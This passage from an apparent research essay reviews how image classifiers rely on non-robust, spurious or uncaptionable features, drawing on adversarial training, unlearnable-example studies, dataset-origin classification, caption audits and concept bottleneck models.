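In a 2019 online discussion of these results, one reader argued that robust features seemed more important, because adding non-robust features to robust ones gained 5 to 15 points, while adding robust features to non-robust ones would gain about 30. Andrew Ilyas replied that such comparisons depend on the size of the perturbations, and that the results don't show either kind to be more important. The reader's figures fairly summarize what each kind adds to the other, but they don't show which kind an ordinary network uses on a picture that contains both.

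The loss of 4.4 points could also be too small or too large an estimate of what non-robust features contribute. It could be too small because the adversarially trained network evidently still depended on some non-robust features, since small perturbations could still fool it fairly often. It could be too large because the network may have learned the robust features less well than it could have. Ilyas and colleagues expect robust training to need more pictures, because it discards part of the information in each one. In the online discussion, andrew_ilyas added that a network's design or size may prevent it from representing some of the features that people use.

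Ordinary networks can rely on non-robust features even when ignoring them would not reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example with two numbers per picture, in which many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Ordinary training finds a boundary that uses a fragile number. Adversarial training finds one that ignores that number and still classifies every picture correctly, with or without an attack.

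### More data and larger networks

If part of the loss comes from a shortage of data, more data should reduce it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated this with hundreds of adversarial training runs on CIFAR-10. They allowed changes of up to 8 brightness levels to each number in a picture. The networks had between 6 and 316 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and learned from 5 to 100 million pictures made by image generators. The results fit the formula

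loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but neither affects E. Better synthetic pictures lower both B and E.

According to the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the synthetic pictures are good. By that standard, the previous record holder was too large for its data. It had 267 million parameters and scored about 70.7% under attack. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59%.

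Their best network trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. It scored 73.71% under attack, a record at the time, and 93.68% on ordinary photographs. The second score is almost three points higher than that of the adversarially trained network from 2019, even though the new network had to withstand much larger perturbations. Most of this improvement didn't require the largest network, since one with 79 million parameters scored 93.11%.

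The best ordinary classifiers get close to 100% on CIFAR-10, so a gap of about six points remains. The gap does not cleanly measure how much accuracy robustness removes, because the classifiers differ in more than adversarial training. A fair comparison would need an ordinary network of the same size trained on the same pictures. The gap also depends on the adjustable weight that Bartoldson and colleagues' training objective gives to accuracy on ordinary pictures relative to accuracy under attack.

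Giving up non-robust features may well reduce accuracy more when the classes are harder to tell apart. Ilyas and colleagues grouped ImageNet into nine kinds of animal because adversarial training on the full dataset was difficult and required too much computation. A classifier may need fewer subtle signals to separate nine broad groups than a thousand narrow classes.

### Attacked pictures that people misread

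The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much data and computation researchers use. To find out why, three members of Bartoldson's team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

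GPT-4 classified the same pictures. The researchers judged a picture invalid if at most one of the four participants chose the original label and no person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. The attack had made the labelled object unrecognisable in some of them. In 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, because the picture now seemed to show something else. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%.

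The study had only three participants, all of them its own researchers, but each did much worse on the attacked pictures than on the originals, so the perturbations evidently made the objects harder for people to recognise. In a picture only 32 pixels wide, a change of 8 levels can sometimes turn one animal into another, although a change of that size is nearly always described as imperceptible. An experiment that excludes every feature reversible within 8 levels therefore excludes some features that people can see and name.

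### When an invisible pattern competes with visible content

To find out which signal a network relies on more, researchers have to put the signals in conflict. The network trained on deterministic targets relied more on non-robust features than on shape, but its training pictures contained perturbations strong enough to make another network misclassify them. These features may therefore have been easier to learn than they are in ordinary photographs.

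*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents a more extreme case. The aim was to let people post photographs online that nobody could use to train a classifier. The method keeps the correct labels and adds to each picture a faint pattern that makes the label too easy to predict.

An adversarial attack looks for changes that raise a network's loss. Huang and colleagues look for changes that lower it:

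choose the network and the changes δ that minimise the average of L(x + δ, y), with each number changed by at most 8 levels

They alternate between training the network for a few steps and adjusting the patterns, until the network makes very few mistakes. A new network can then get a loss close to zero on these pictures by learning the patterns, so it has little reason to learn what a cat looks like. Each picture can have its own pattern, or all the pictures in a class can share one. The table shows how ResNet-18 did on ordinary test photographs:

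| Dataset | Pattern | Accuracy after training on original pictures | Accuracy after training on altered pictures | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | One per picture | 94.8% | 19.9% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | One per class | 95.0% | 16.4% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | One per picture | 60.4% | 12.2% | 19% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | One per class | 76.5% | 2.7% | 2% |

The training pictures still had their visible content and correct labels. Adversarially trained networks show that robust features can support more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the networks trained on the altered pictures learned almost nothing useful from those features. A person would caption the altered pictures the same way as the originals, so searching the captions could not reveal why the networks failed.

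Even a random pattern had this effect if every picture in a class shared it, although stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Such a pattern has no connection with cats or ships outside the altered dataset, so it is certainly spurious.

One explanation is that the patterns are easier to learn than objects. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained a linear classifier on the patterns alone. It fitted 100% of the labels for Huang and colleagues' patterns, compared with 53.88% for ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. But this kind of simplicity isn't essential, because a different set of patterns also made CIFAR-10 unlearnable for a deep network, even though the linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of their labels.

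### How far the preference goes

Accuracy collapses only when nearly every training picture has a pattern. When Huang and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 unaltered, a network trained on the whole set scored about 87%. Training on only the unaltered 20% gave 84.3%, so the other 40,000 pictures added less than three percentage points. The network apparently learned what objects look like mostly from the unaltered pictures.

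Natural spurious features rarely appear in every picture, so they would seldom cause such a complete failure. But some newer patterns are harder to dilute with unaltered pictures. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), a network trained on an unaltered half of the data scored 91.16%, and adding altered pictures lowered this to 69.68%.

Adversarial training also weakens the effect, because it stops a network from relying on such small patterns. It restored accuracy to about 79% in Huang and colleagues' tests. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced patterns designed to survive adversarial training, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could still train a network on the pictures after changing the training settings.

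Heavy alterations to the training pictures can work about as well. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, first trained a network on the pictures containing the patterns, so that it depended on them. They then searched for combinations of operations, such as shearing and blurring, that raised this network's loss the most without destroying the visible content. A new network trained with these operations reached 80.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Huang and colleagues' patterns. Choosing the operations at random gave 77.29%, so most of the recovery didn't depend on the search.

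A network with low accuracy may still have learned the visible content. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues took networks trained on several kinds of unlearnable data and retrained only the last layer, using 5,000 unaltered pictures. A network trained on pictures with perturbations that raise the loss then reached 69.99% accuracy, while an untrained network whose last layer was trained the same way reached 35.97%. The first network had therefore learned useful features that its original last layer didn't use well. Networks trained on Huang and colleagues' patterns reached only 39.56% with one pattern per picture and 34.09% with one per class.

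All these networks started from random numbers, but engineers often start with a network that has already learned from another dataset. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, tested networks pretrained on ImageNet:

| Network | Original CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Huang and colleagues' patterns | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 70% |
| VGG-11 | 88.39% | 80.90% | 90% |

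A network that can already recognise objects depends less on the pattern. When Li and colleagues replaced more and more of ResNet-18's pretrained layers with random ones, its accuracy steadily fell. But pretraining isn't a reliable defence. Li and colleagues also designed patterns that push even a pretrained network towards labelling pictures of one class as another, and these lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40%.

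How much a network relies on an invisible pattern over visible content therefore depends on how consistently the pattern predicts the label, how easy it is to learn, and what the network has already learned. Researchers optimised most of these patterns to be easy to learn, but the faint signals in ordinary photographs were not. The experiments show that an invisible feature can displace visible content, but they can't show how often this happens in an ordinary classifier.

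### Why none of these figures is the share that language misses

To estimate how much accuracy depends on shortcuts that a language-based audit misses, one would have to count features that are both spurious and uncaptionable. Non-robust features are a different group, although the two overlap:

| | Captions usually include it | Captions usually leave it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withstands the permitted changes | Grass | The exact spacing of stripes |
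| Reversible by the permitted changes | An animal that 8 brightness levels can disguise | A faint pattern in an unlearnable example |

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how large a change the attacker is allowed to make. In the toy model with 10,000 weak numbers, shifting each number by 0.06 reversed the sign of their average, which made the average a non-robust feature. If the attacker can shift each number by only 0.02, the average still has the right sign 84% of the time, so it counts as robust, though it is just as hard to see.

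Some features that captions omit withstand small changes. Dang and colleagues mention a method that makes networks less accurate by altering a single pixel in each training picture. If the alteration is large enough that a change of 8 levels can't undo it, the feature is robust, but hardly anyone would mention a single altered pixel in a caption.

A feature can be non-robust without being spurious. The networks trained on the relabelled sets did better on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later, than their original test scores would predict. At least some non-robust features therefore still predict the labels of new photographs of the same kind, even if they would fail on noisier ones.

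Even a perfect measurement of how much accuracy depends on non-robust features would not determine how much depends on spurious features that captions miss. Suppose a classifier gets 40 pictures right because of non-robust features and 60 because of robust ones, and captions miss all the non-robust features. If 10 of the 40 depend on spurious features and 5 of the 60 depend on a spurious texture that nobody can describe, an audit of captions misses the spurious features behind 15 correct answers. That number falls to 0 if all the non-robust features stay predictive in use and every spurious texture has a name. It rises to 60 if all the non-robust features are spurious and 20 of the 60 depend on the indescribable texture. Measured reliance on non-robust features would be 40 in all three cases.

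## How much of a dataset's signal passes through captions

To measure what captions leave out, which perturbation experiments can't do, one can train a classifier on pictures and another on captions of the same pictures, then compare their accuracy. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) did this for the task of guessing which of three web collections a picture came from. The classifier trained on long captions retained about two thirds of the picture classifier's accuracy above chance, but it is disputed what the picture classifier was responding to.

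### Guessing where a picture came from

Ordinary classes are awkward for this comparison because a caption containing the word "cow" reveals the label, and some of what a classifier learns about cows is true of cows everywhere. The name of a collection has no agreed visual meaning, so a classifier that can tell which collection a picture belongs to must have found some difference in how people gathered, selected or processed the pictures. Any such difference becomes a spurious feature when researchers take different classes from different collections, as they did with the COVID-19 X-rays.

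Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to tell which of three image collections a picture came from. All three collections were meant to be broad. YFCC contains 100 million pictures from Flickr, CC has 12 million from across the web, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. After training on a million pictures from each, the network identified the source of new pictures with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. As a control, Liu and He trained networks to tell apart three random samples from YFCC alone. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures.

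Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the same task on 100 pictures each. They could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, but they averaged only 45.4% accuracy, a retained share of 24%. The 14 who had worked in computer vision did no better than the rest. Participants associated YFCC with people and scenery, and DataComp with products and white backgrounds. A few mentioned high or low resolution.

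Networks can also separate collections that people tried to make alike. ImageNetV2 is a test set meant to replicate how ImageNet's test set was collected, and Liu and He say the pictures in the two look very much alike. A classifier trained on 8,000 pictures from each still told them apart 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Liu and He acknowledge that they don't know exactly what their networks detect.

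### What survives in a caption

Zeng and colleagues repeated the three-way task with a shorter training run and got 82.0% accuracy. They then converted every picture into several forms that each keep only part of its information. For each form, they trained a new classifier on the converted pictures and tested it on new pictures converted the same way, to see whether that information was enough to do the task.

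LLaVA 1.5, a model that can describe pictures, captioned each image with either a sentence or a paragraph. A language model was then trained to predict from the caption which dataset the image came from.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole pictures | 82.0% | 100% |
| High frequencies, in grey | 79.2% | 94% |
| Pictures rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% | 91% |
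| Outlines of objects | 73.2% | 82% |
| Low frequencies, in grey | 70.4% | 76% |
| Long captions | 66.1% | 67% |
| Short captions | 63.8% | 63% |
| Boxes labelled with object names | 61.9% | 59% |
| New pictures generated from the short captions | 58.1% | 51% |
| Average colour | 48.5% | 31% |

For long captions, for example, R = (66.1 − 33.3) / (82.0 − 33.3) ≈ 67%.

These shares can't be added because the signals overlap, as with the blurred photographs. The shares for long captions and high frequencies would sum to 161%. Out of 100 pictures, the classifiers in effect recognise 73 from the whole picture, 49 from the caption and 69 from high frequencies. On the same assumption as before, at least 49 + 69 − 73 = 45 can be recognised from the caption alone and also from high frequencies alone. So nearly every picture whose caption reveals the collection also reveals it through fine detail,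 and these accuracies don't show which of the two the picture classifier used.

Zeng and colleagues measured some overlaps by giving a classifier two conversions at once. In this test, labelled boxes alone gave 61.5% accuracy and outlines alone gave 73.1%. The two together also gave 73.1%, so the names of the objects added nothing to their outlines. Combining the boxes with pixel-shuffled pictures, which keep only colour, gave 68.9%, well above the 61.5% for boxes alone and the 52.2% for shuffled pixels alone. They didn't test captions together with fine detail, which would have shown how much the captions add.

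The third of the signal that long captions lose isn't a measure of what resists description either. Captions often leave out the exact outlines and arrangement of objects, which people can easily see. A better captioner might include more of this detail, and a better language model might get more out of the same text. But lengthening captions from a sentence to a paragraph raised accuracy by only 2.3 points, so longer captions of the same kind would probably not close the gap.

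An auditor also has to turn the captions into a short report, which can lose more of the signal. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-4o 120 long captions from each collection and asked it to identify which collection new captions came from. It scored 52.9%, a retained share of 40%. Asked to summarise the differences, it described outdoor scenes and groups of people in YFCC, isolated objects on plain backgrounds in DataComp, and a mixture in CC. These descriptions are probably accurate, but the classifier trained on a million captions per collection evidently learned regularities that GPT-4o did not pick up from a few hundred examples.

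The caption classifier also beat the human experts by about 20 points, even though the experts could see the pictures. Their low score is therefore poor evidence that the signal is invisible. A person can easily see a dining table in a picture without noticing that one collection has slightly more of them.

### The case for resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these classifiers mostly detect each picture's size before resizing. Among pictures about 100 pixels across, DataComp is the most common source, while at 640 pixels CC is more common. Liu and He note that the network can't use resolution directly, because software first converts every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. But resizing leaves traces, and an enlarged thumbnail is also blurrier than a shrunken large photograph.

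Saleknia and Sabokrou were struck by one of Liu and He's smaller networks, which scored 72.4% with only 7,000 parameters. They doubt that such a simple network could beat experts by understanding what the pictures show. They trained three larger networks, already pretrained on ImageNet, with 10,000 pictures from each collection, and ran several tests:

| Test | ConvNeXt V2 | MViTv2 | EfficientViT |
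| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 84.2% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy after two-step resizing | 70.9% | 68.4% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy on residual images | 88.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| 100-pixel textures assigned to DataComp | 808 of 1,000 | 746 of 1,000 | 831 of 1,000 |
| 640-pixel textures assigned to CC | 510 of 1,000 | 493 of 1,000 | 571 of 1,000 |

The textures were computer-generated patterns that showed nothing recognisable. Two-step resizing shrank each picture to 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224, to weaken the traces of its original size. To make a residual image, the researchers shrank a picture to 224 pixels, enlarged it back to its original size, and subtracted the original from the result, leaving the error that resizing introduced.

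Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to measure the difference in content separately. DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, converted each picture into a list of numbers, and a clustering program sorted the lists into three groups without using the collection labels. When the groups were matched to the collections as favorably as possible, only 47.0% of the pictures were in the right group. The margin above chance was 27% of ConvNeXt V2's. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure put 81.8% of pictures in the right class. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the accuracy of supervised classifiers suggests.

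If they are right, a caption-based audit of the picture classifier would probably name the wrong cause. It would report outdoor scenes and white backgrounds, which do differ between the collections, even though the classifier relied mainly on traces of size.

### How strong the resolution evidence is

The textures give good evidence that image size affects which dataset the network chooses. ConvNeXt V2 assigned 808 of them to DataComp at 100 pixels, but only 226 at 640 pixels. However, the textures contained little else that the network could use, so it might still rely mostly on content in ordinary photographs. A more direct test would shrink real photographs to 100 pixels before the usual processing and count how many answers change.

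Two-step resizing lowered ConvNeXt V2's accuracy by 13 points, but the network kept 74% of its above-chance accuracy. Some of the drop must also come from losing real detail, since a 112-pixel picture has a quarter as many pixels as a 224-pixel one.

Liu and He had already run a harsher version of this test, reducing all the training and test pictures to 64 by 64 pixels. A network still scored 78.4%, a retained share of 88%. A thumbnail and a large photograph should look about equally sharp at that size, so differences in blur can't explain most of the 78.4%. At 32 by 32 pixels, the network scored 68.4%, a retained share of 68%. Liu and He had a hundred times as many training pictures, which may be why their network lost less.

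Fainter traces of an image's original size could still survive. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, warn that a network can easily tell whether a small picture was originally 2,048 or 1,536 pixels wide, even if the interpolation method varies at random. Liu and He's test is therefore strong evidence against blur as the main signal, but weaker evidence against other traces of size.

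The networks' high scores on the residual images are hard to interpret. A large photograph loses fine detail when it shrinks to 224 pixels, so its residual contains the edges of objects, lettering and texture, which reflect the photograph's content as well as its size. A 100-pixel thumbnail loses very little when software enlarges it and shrinks it back, so its residual should be almost blank. This difference makes the original size much more obvious than it is in an ordinary resized picture, which may explain why the networks did better on residuals than on the pictures themselves. The test shows that residuals are enough to identify the collection, but it does not show that a network uses the same signal in ordinary pictures.

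Saleknia and Sabokrou also think accuracy rises with more training data because more pictures give the network a better estimate of how sizes are distributed in each collection. But they show that 2,000 pictures are enough for a nearly perfect estimate of CC's distribution, and accuracy in Liu and He's experiments kept rising well beyond that, from 72.4% with 10,000 pictures per collection to 84.7% with a million. A better estimate of the sizes therefore can't be the whole reason for the rise, though resolution could still be responsible if the network needed the extra pictures to learn to detect faint traces.

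### Why clustering may miss differences in content

A clustering program groups pictures by their strongest differences, which may have little to do with which collection they came from. Suppose two collections of equal size each contain half animals and half vehicles, but 90% of the pictures in the first are outdoors and only 10% in the second. If an encoder separates animals from vehicles more strongly than outdoors from indoors, one cluster will contain the animals and the other the vehicles. Half of each cluster will come from each collection, so clustering will identify the collection 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Sorting the pictures by whether they are outdoors would identify it 90% of the time.

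Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, point out that class labels in general may not match the clusters in the data. Saleknia and Sabokrou partly addressed this by trying between two and ten clusters, and the match with the collections stayed weak. In the example, four clusters would have been enough to reveal the difference. But web collections contain far more than ten kinds of picture, so this check doesn't rule out the problem.

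A linear classifier trained on the same DINOv2 features scored 66.9%, compared with 47.0% for clustering. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute such gaps to training with labels, which leads a classifier to exploit any trace that helps. To support this, they used a program to increase the resolution of DataComp pictures without changing what they showed. Clustering scored 50.0% at separating the new versions from the originals, no better than chance, while a linear classifier scored 76.6%.

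That test shows that the trace is present in the features and that clustering doesn't pick it up. Clustering could miss a modest difference in subject matter for the same reason, and Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that it does. They trained a simple classifier on a list of which ImageNet objects each picture contained, and it scored 52.0%. Using their long captions gave 66.1%. Both scores are higher than the 47.0% that Saleknia and Sabokrou treat as the remaining difference in content, though traces of resolution in the object lists and captions could also explain this.

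### Traces that reach the captions

Although captions are text, the model that writes them receives the image's pixels. LLaVA 1.5 uses a CLIP image encoder, and Ramos and colleagues found that such encoders register resizing. Without mentioning that a picture is blurry, a captioner might describe it in vaguer terms or leave out small objects.

Suppose the pictures in DataComp and CC showed the same things, but 70% of DataComp's were small and blurry, compared with 20% of CC's. If the captioner mentions a background object in 80% of sharp pictures and 40% of blurry ones, it will mention one in 52% of DataComp's pictures and 72% of CC's. A program that answers "CC" when the caption mentions a background object and "DataComp" when it doesn't will be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who read these captions would conclude that CC has busier scenes, although the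 difference is in resolution.

The pictures generated from short captions have this problem too. Zeng and colleagues used the same generator for all three collections, so the new pictures can't contain pixel traces copied directly from the originals. Their 58.1% shows that the words alone carry a good deal of signal, but the resolution of the originals may have influenced the wording. The autoencoder has a similar weakness. It reduces each picture to a list of numbers a sixteenth as long and then rebuilds it, which probably removes many compression marks, but an accurate reconstruction of a blurry picture will also be blurry.

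Content and size may also be correlated for ordinary reasons. If online shops post small product photographs on white backgrounds, the phrase "white background" will predict a small picture even when a person writes the caption. Both studies' findings about what is sufficient to identify a collection could then be correct, and the studies would conflict only on which signal the picture classifier uses.

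### An experiment that could decide between them

An easy first step would be to train a simple classifier on only each picture's original width and height. A trace of the original size can't contain more information about the collection than the size itself. If width and height gave only 55% accuracy, for example, resolution alone could not explain a score of 84%. A high score would show only that resolution could explain most of the result.

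The main experiment would remove the traces and then repeat the comparison between pictures and captions. It could follow the model of Van Hoorick and Vondrick, who wanted a network to detect whether a photograph had been cropped without using the change in size. They resized each picture three times to random dimensions, with a randomly chosen interpolation method, before shrinking it to a thumbnail. When they replaced cropping with an equivalent change in size, the network's accuracy fell to chance (50%).

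Their photographs were all large, but web collections include thumbnails, whose missing detail can't be restored. Researchers would therefore have to shrink every picture to about the size of the smallest ones before the random resizing, or leave the small ones out. Shrinking is safer, because leaving pictures out might change the mix of subjects. Researchers could test the shrinking by taking large photographs from one collection, reducing a random half to thumbnails, and putting both halves through the full procedure. If it worked, a network should be unable to tell the halves apart.

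They would next caption the treated pictures and train one new classifier on the pictures and another on the captions. If neither accuracy changed much, resolution could not be the main signal. If the picture classifier fell to 70% while the long-caption classifier stayed at 66.1%, the share of the signal that captions retain would rise from 67% to 89%, and most of what captions seemed to miss would have been traces of resolution. If the caption classifier's accuracy also fell, some of its original score probably came from traces that had affected the wording, although the captioner might also be missing real detail.

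A separate test could measure more directly how resolution affects the wording of captions. A captioner would describe each large photograph twice, once as it is and once after software had shrunk it to 100 pixels and enlarged it again. If a language model could tell the two sets apart, the captions would contain information about resolution.

Saleknia and Sabokrou warn that if one trace is removed, a supervised classifier will probably use another, such as a mark left by compression. A fall in accuracy after the removal would therefore support their explanation, but any remaining accuracy might not come from content. Neither Liu and He nor Zeng and colleagues appear to have published a reply, and no later study seems to have removed the traces of size and compared pictures with captions again.

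## What a vocabulary of concepts leaves unexplained

Comparing pictures with captions shows how much of a dataset's signal the captions preserve, but a classifier may use only some of that signal. Another approach starts with the classifier, replacing the numbers it computes from a picture with scores for named concepts, such as "striped" or "snow", and measuring how well those scores alone predict the label. The lost accuracy is a poor estimate of what unnamed features contribute, though it may reflect some of them, because a concept score can carry unnamed signals too.

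### The completeness score

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a network base every decision on a list of named concepts. The network first scores a picture for "whiskers", "wheels" and so on, and a simple classifier then predicts the label from these scores alone.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to measure how much a list of concepts captures. They split a trained network into a first part Φ, which turns a picture x into internal numbers, and a second part h, which turns those numbers into a label. Each concept is a direction in the space of internal numbers, and its score is high when the numbers point that way. A small extra network g tries to rebuild the internal numbers from the concept scores v(x). The completeness score is

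η = (best accuracy of h(g(v(x))) for any g − chance) / (accuracy of h(Φ(x)) − chance)

This is the retained share again, with concept scores as the restricted input and the network's own second part making the decision.

A completeness score can be low even when the list names nearly every concept the network uses. Yeh and colleagues describe a network that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present, with each concept appearing in a random half of the pictures. If the list is missing one concept, the others don't help predict the answer, and completeness is 0%. Adding the missing concept raises it to 100%.

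A high score doesn't show that the concepts reproduce the network's decisions either, because the formula counts correct labels, not agreement between the network and its rebuilt version. If each gets 80 of 100 pictures right, completeness is 100%, yet they could disagree on 40 pictures. The concepts also need not mean anything to people. Yeh and colleagues search for directions that give high completeness and warn that if these make no sense to a person, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain.

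### Concepts with a residual

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, built bottlenecks from networks that were already trained. For each concept, they took 50 pairs of pictures with and without it and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their internal numbers. The direction perpendicular to the boundary became the concept vector c. A new picture gets the score

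score = f(x) · c / ‖c‖²

where f(x) is the list of internal numbers. A second linear classifier, which uses as few concepts as it can, predicts the label from the scores.

They then froze this classifier and trained another, called the residual, to correct its mistakes using all the internal numbers. The final prediction adds the two outputs together. The table gives accuracy for the first three datasets and the AUC for the two collections of skin lesions:

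| Dataset | Concepts alone | With residual | Original network | Retained share, concepts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 74% |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 58.8% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 96% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 97% |
| ISIC, skin lesions | 0.736 | 0.801 | 0.821 | 74% |

The largest loss in accuracy was on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, where the list had 170 concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that the list was too short for such fine distinctions. They replaced it with 527 everyday phrases, using CLIP's text encoder to turn each phrase into a concept vector, and accuracy rose to 60.0%. The longer list recovered almost half of the lost accuracy, so not all of the loss was due to features that resist description.

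The residual recovers most of the rest, but nobody can interpret it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it mainly changes predictions that were wrong, though they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck. If an engineer deletes "snow" from the concept list because it is a shortcut, the residual can still detect snow.

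The benefit of the residual also varies. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), a similar residual improved results only slightly on several other datasets. Even a large improvement wouldn't measure the contribution of features without names, since the residual also picks up features that have names but are missing from the list or badly scored.

### How a named score carries other signals

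Concept scores can contain information from outside the concepts, which researchers call information leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stores a basketball team's name in its score for "young", because the name helps it predict that a person is male.

Leakage is possible because a score is a number with many decimal places. If zebras usually score 0.9 for "striped" and tigers 0.8, the word applies equally to both animals, but the final classifier can use the difference in scores to tell them apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated this on artificial data in which the concepts had no connection with the labels. A bottleneck with graded scores still classified the data accurately. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%.

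The same thing can happen with compression. Suppose compressing a picture shifts its internal numbers by δ. Each concept score then changes by δ · c / ‖c‖², which is zero only if the concept vector is exactly perpendicular to the shift. The CLIP network used for CIFAR-100 outputs 1,024 numbers. If the 170 concept vectors pointed in random directions, their scores together would preserve about √(170/1024) ≈ 41% of the length of the shift. With 527 vectors, it would be about 72%. Real concept vectors aren't random, so these figures are rough, but they show that scores for a list of objects and materials could preserve much of a compression trace. The final classifier could then use the trace, even though its weights would be labeled only with the names of objects.

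A concept bottleneck's accuracy can overstate how much named features explain, and a short list of concepts can understate it. Both errors can occur in the same experiment, so the accuracy lost by using the bottleneck is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much features without names contribute.

### Concepts that mean nothing

If leakage matters, meaningless concepts should also do well. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that they can. They defined a random concept as a weighted sum of the internal numbers with randomly drawn weights. With k random concepts and d internal numbers, the average squared error in copying one output of the original linear classifier is at most

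λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

where w is the list of that classifier's weights and λ is the largest variance of the internal numbers in any direction. The second case is just algebra, because 1,024 random sums of 1,024 unknown numbers are enough to solve for all the unknowns. In the first case, going from 170 to 527 concepts lowers the limit from 83% to 49% of its maximum, whatever names the concepts have. Some of the improvement that Yuksekgonul and colleagues got from a longer list may therefore have come from having more numbers and not from better words.

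In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of named bottleneck did about as well on CIFAR-100 as random ones of the same size. They also argue that fewer than d random concepts can be enough, because a network's internal numbers usually vary in far fewer than d independent ways.

Names seem to matter more when each class may use only a few concepts. Srivastava and colleagues limited the final classifier to an average of five per class. They compared random concepts with two methods that use a language model to suggest concepts. LF-CBM scores the suggestions with CLIP, while their own VLG-CBM uses an object detector to look for them in the training pictures:

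| Dataset and network | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, network trained on these birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

If the original CLIP classifier scores 70.1% on CIFAR-100, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues found, VLG-CBM retains 94% of that classifier's accuracy above chance, while random concepts retain only 41%. But in the last row, random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points, presumably because the network had already learned to separate the species, so almost any direction in its activations helped.

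Another problem with VLG-CBM is that, when it labels a training picture, its detector looks only for concepts that the language model listed for the picture's correct class. If "long tail" is on the list for leopards but not for squirrels, every squirrel in the training set gets the label "no long tail". The bottleneck can then do well by learning to recognise leopards and outputting "long tail" for them. Its high accuracy with five concepts may partly reflect class information in the concept labels.

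### Checking whether scores deserve their names

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concept names on computer-drawn shapes, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every concept. They trained a final classifier on the concept scores as usual, then replaced it with the correct fixed rule for turning concepts into classes. The rule works only if each score measures the concept it is named after. With 36 classes, guessing would be right 3% of the time.

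| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores correct | Trained final classifier | Correct fixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels for a different kind of picture | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, the detector in VLG-CBM | 85% | 100% | 4% |

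The trained classifier was almost perfect in every row, so readers could not tell from its accuracy that some of the scores were nearly meaningless. Grounding DINO's 85% is also misleading, because the model often failed to detect the concepts. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so answering "no" would usually be correct.

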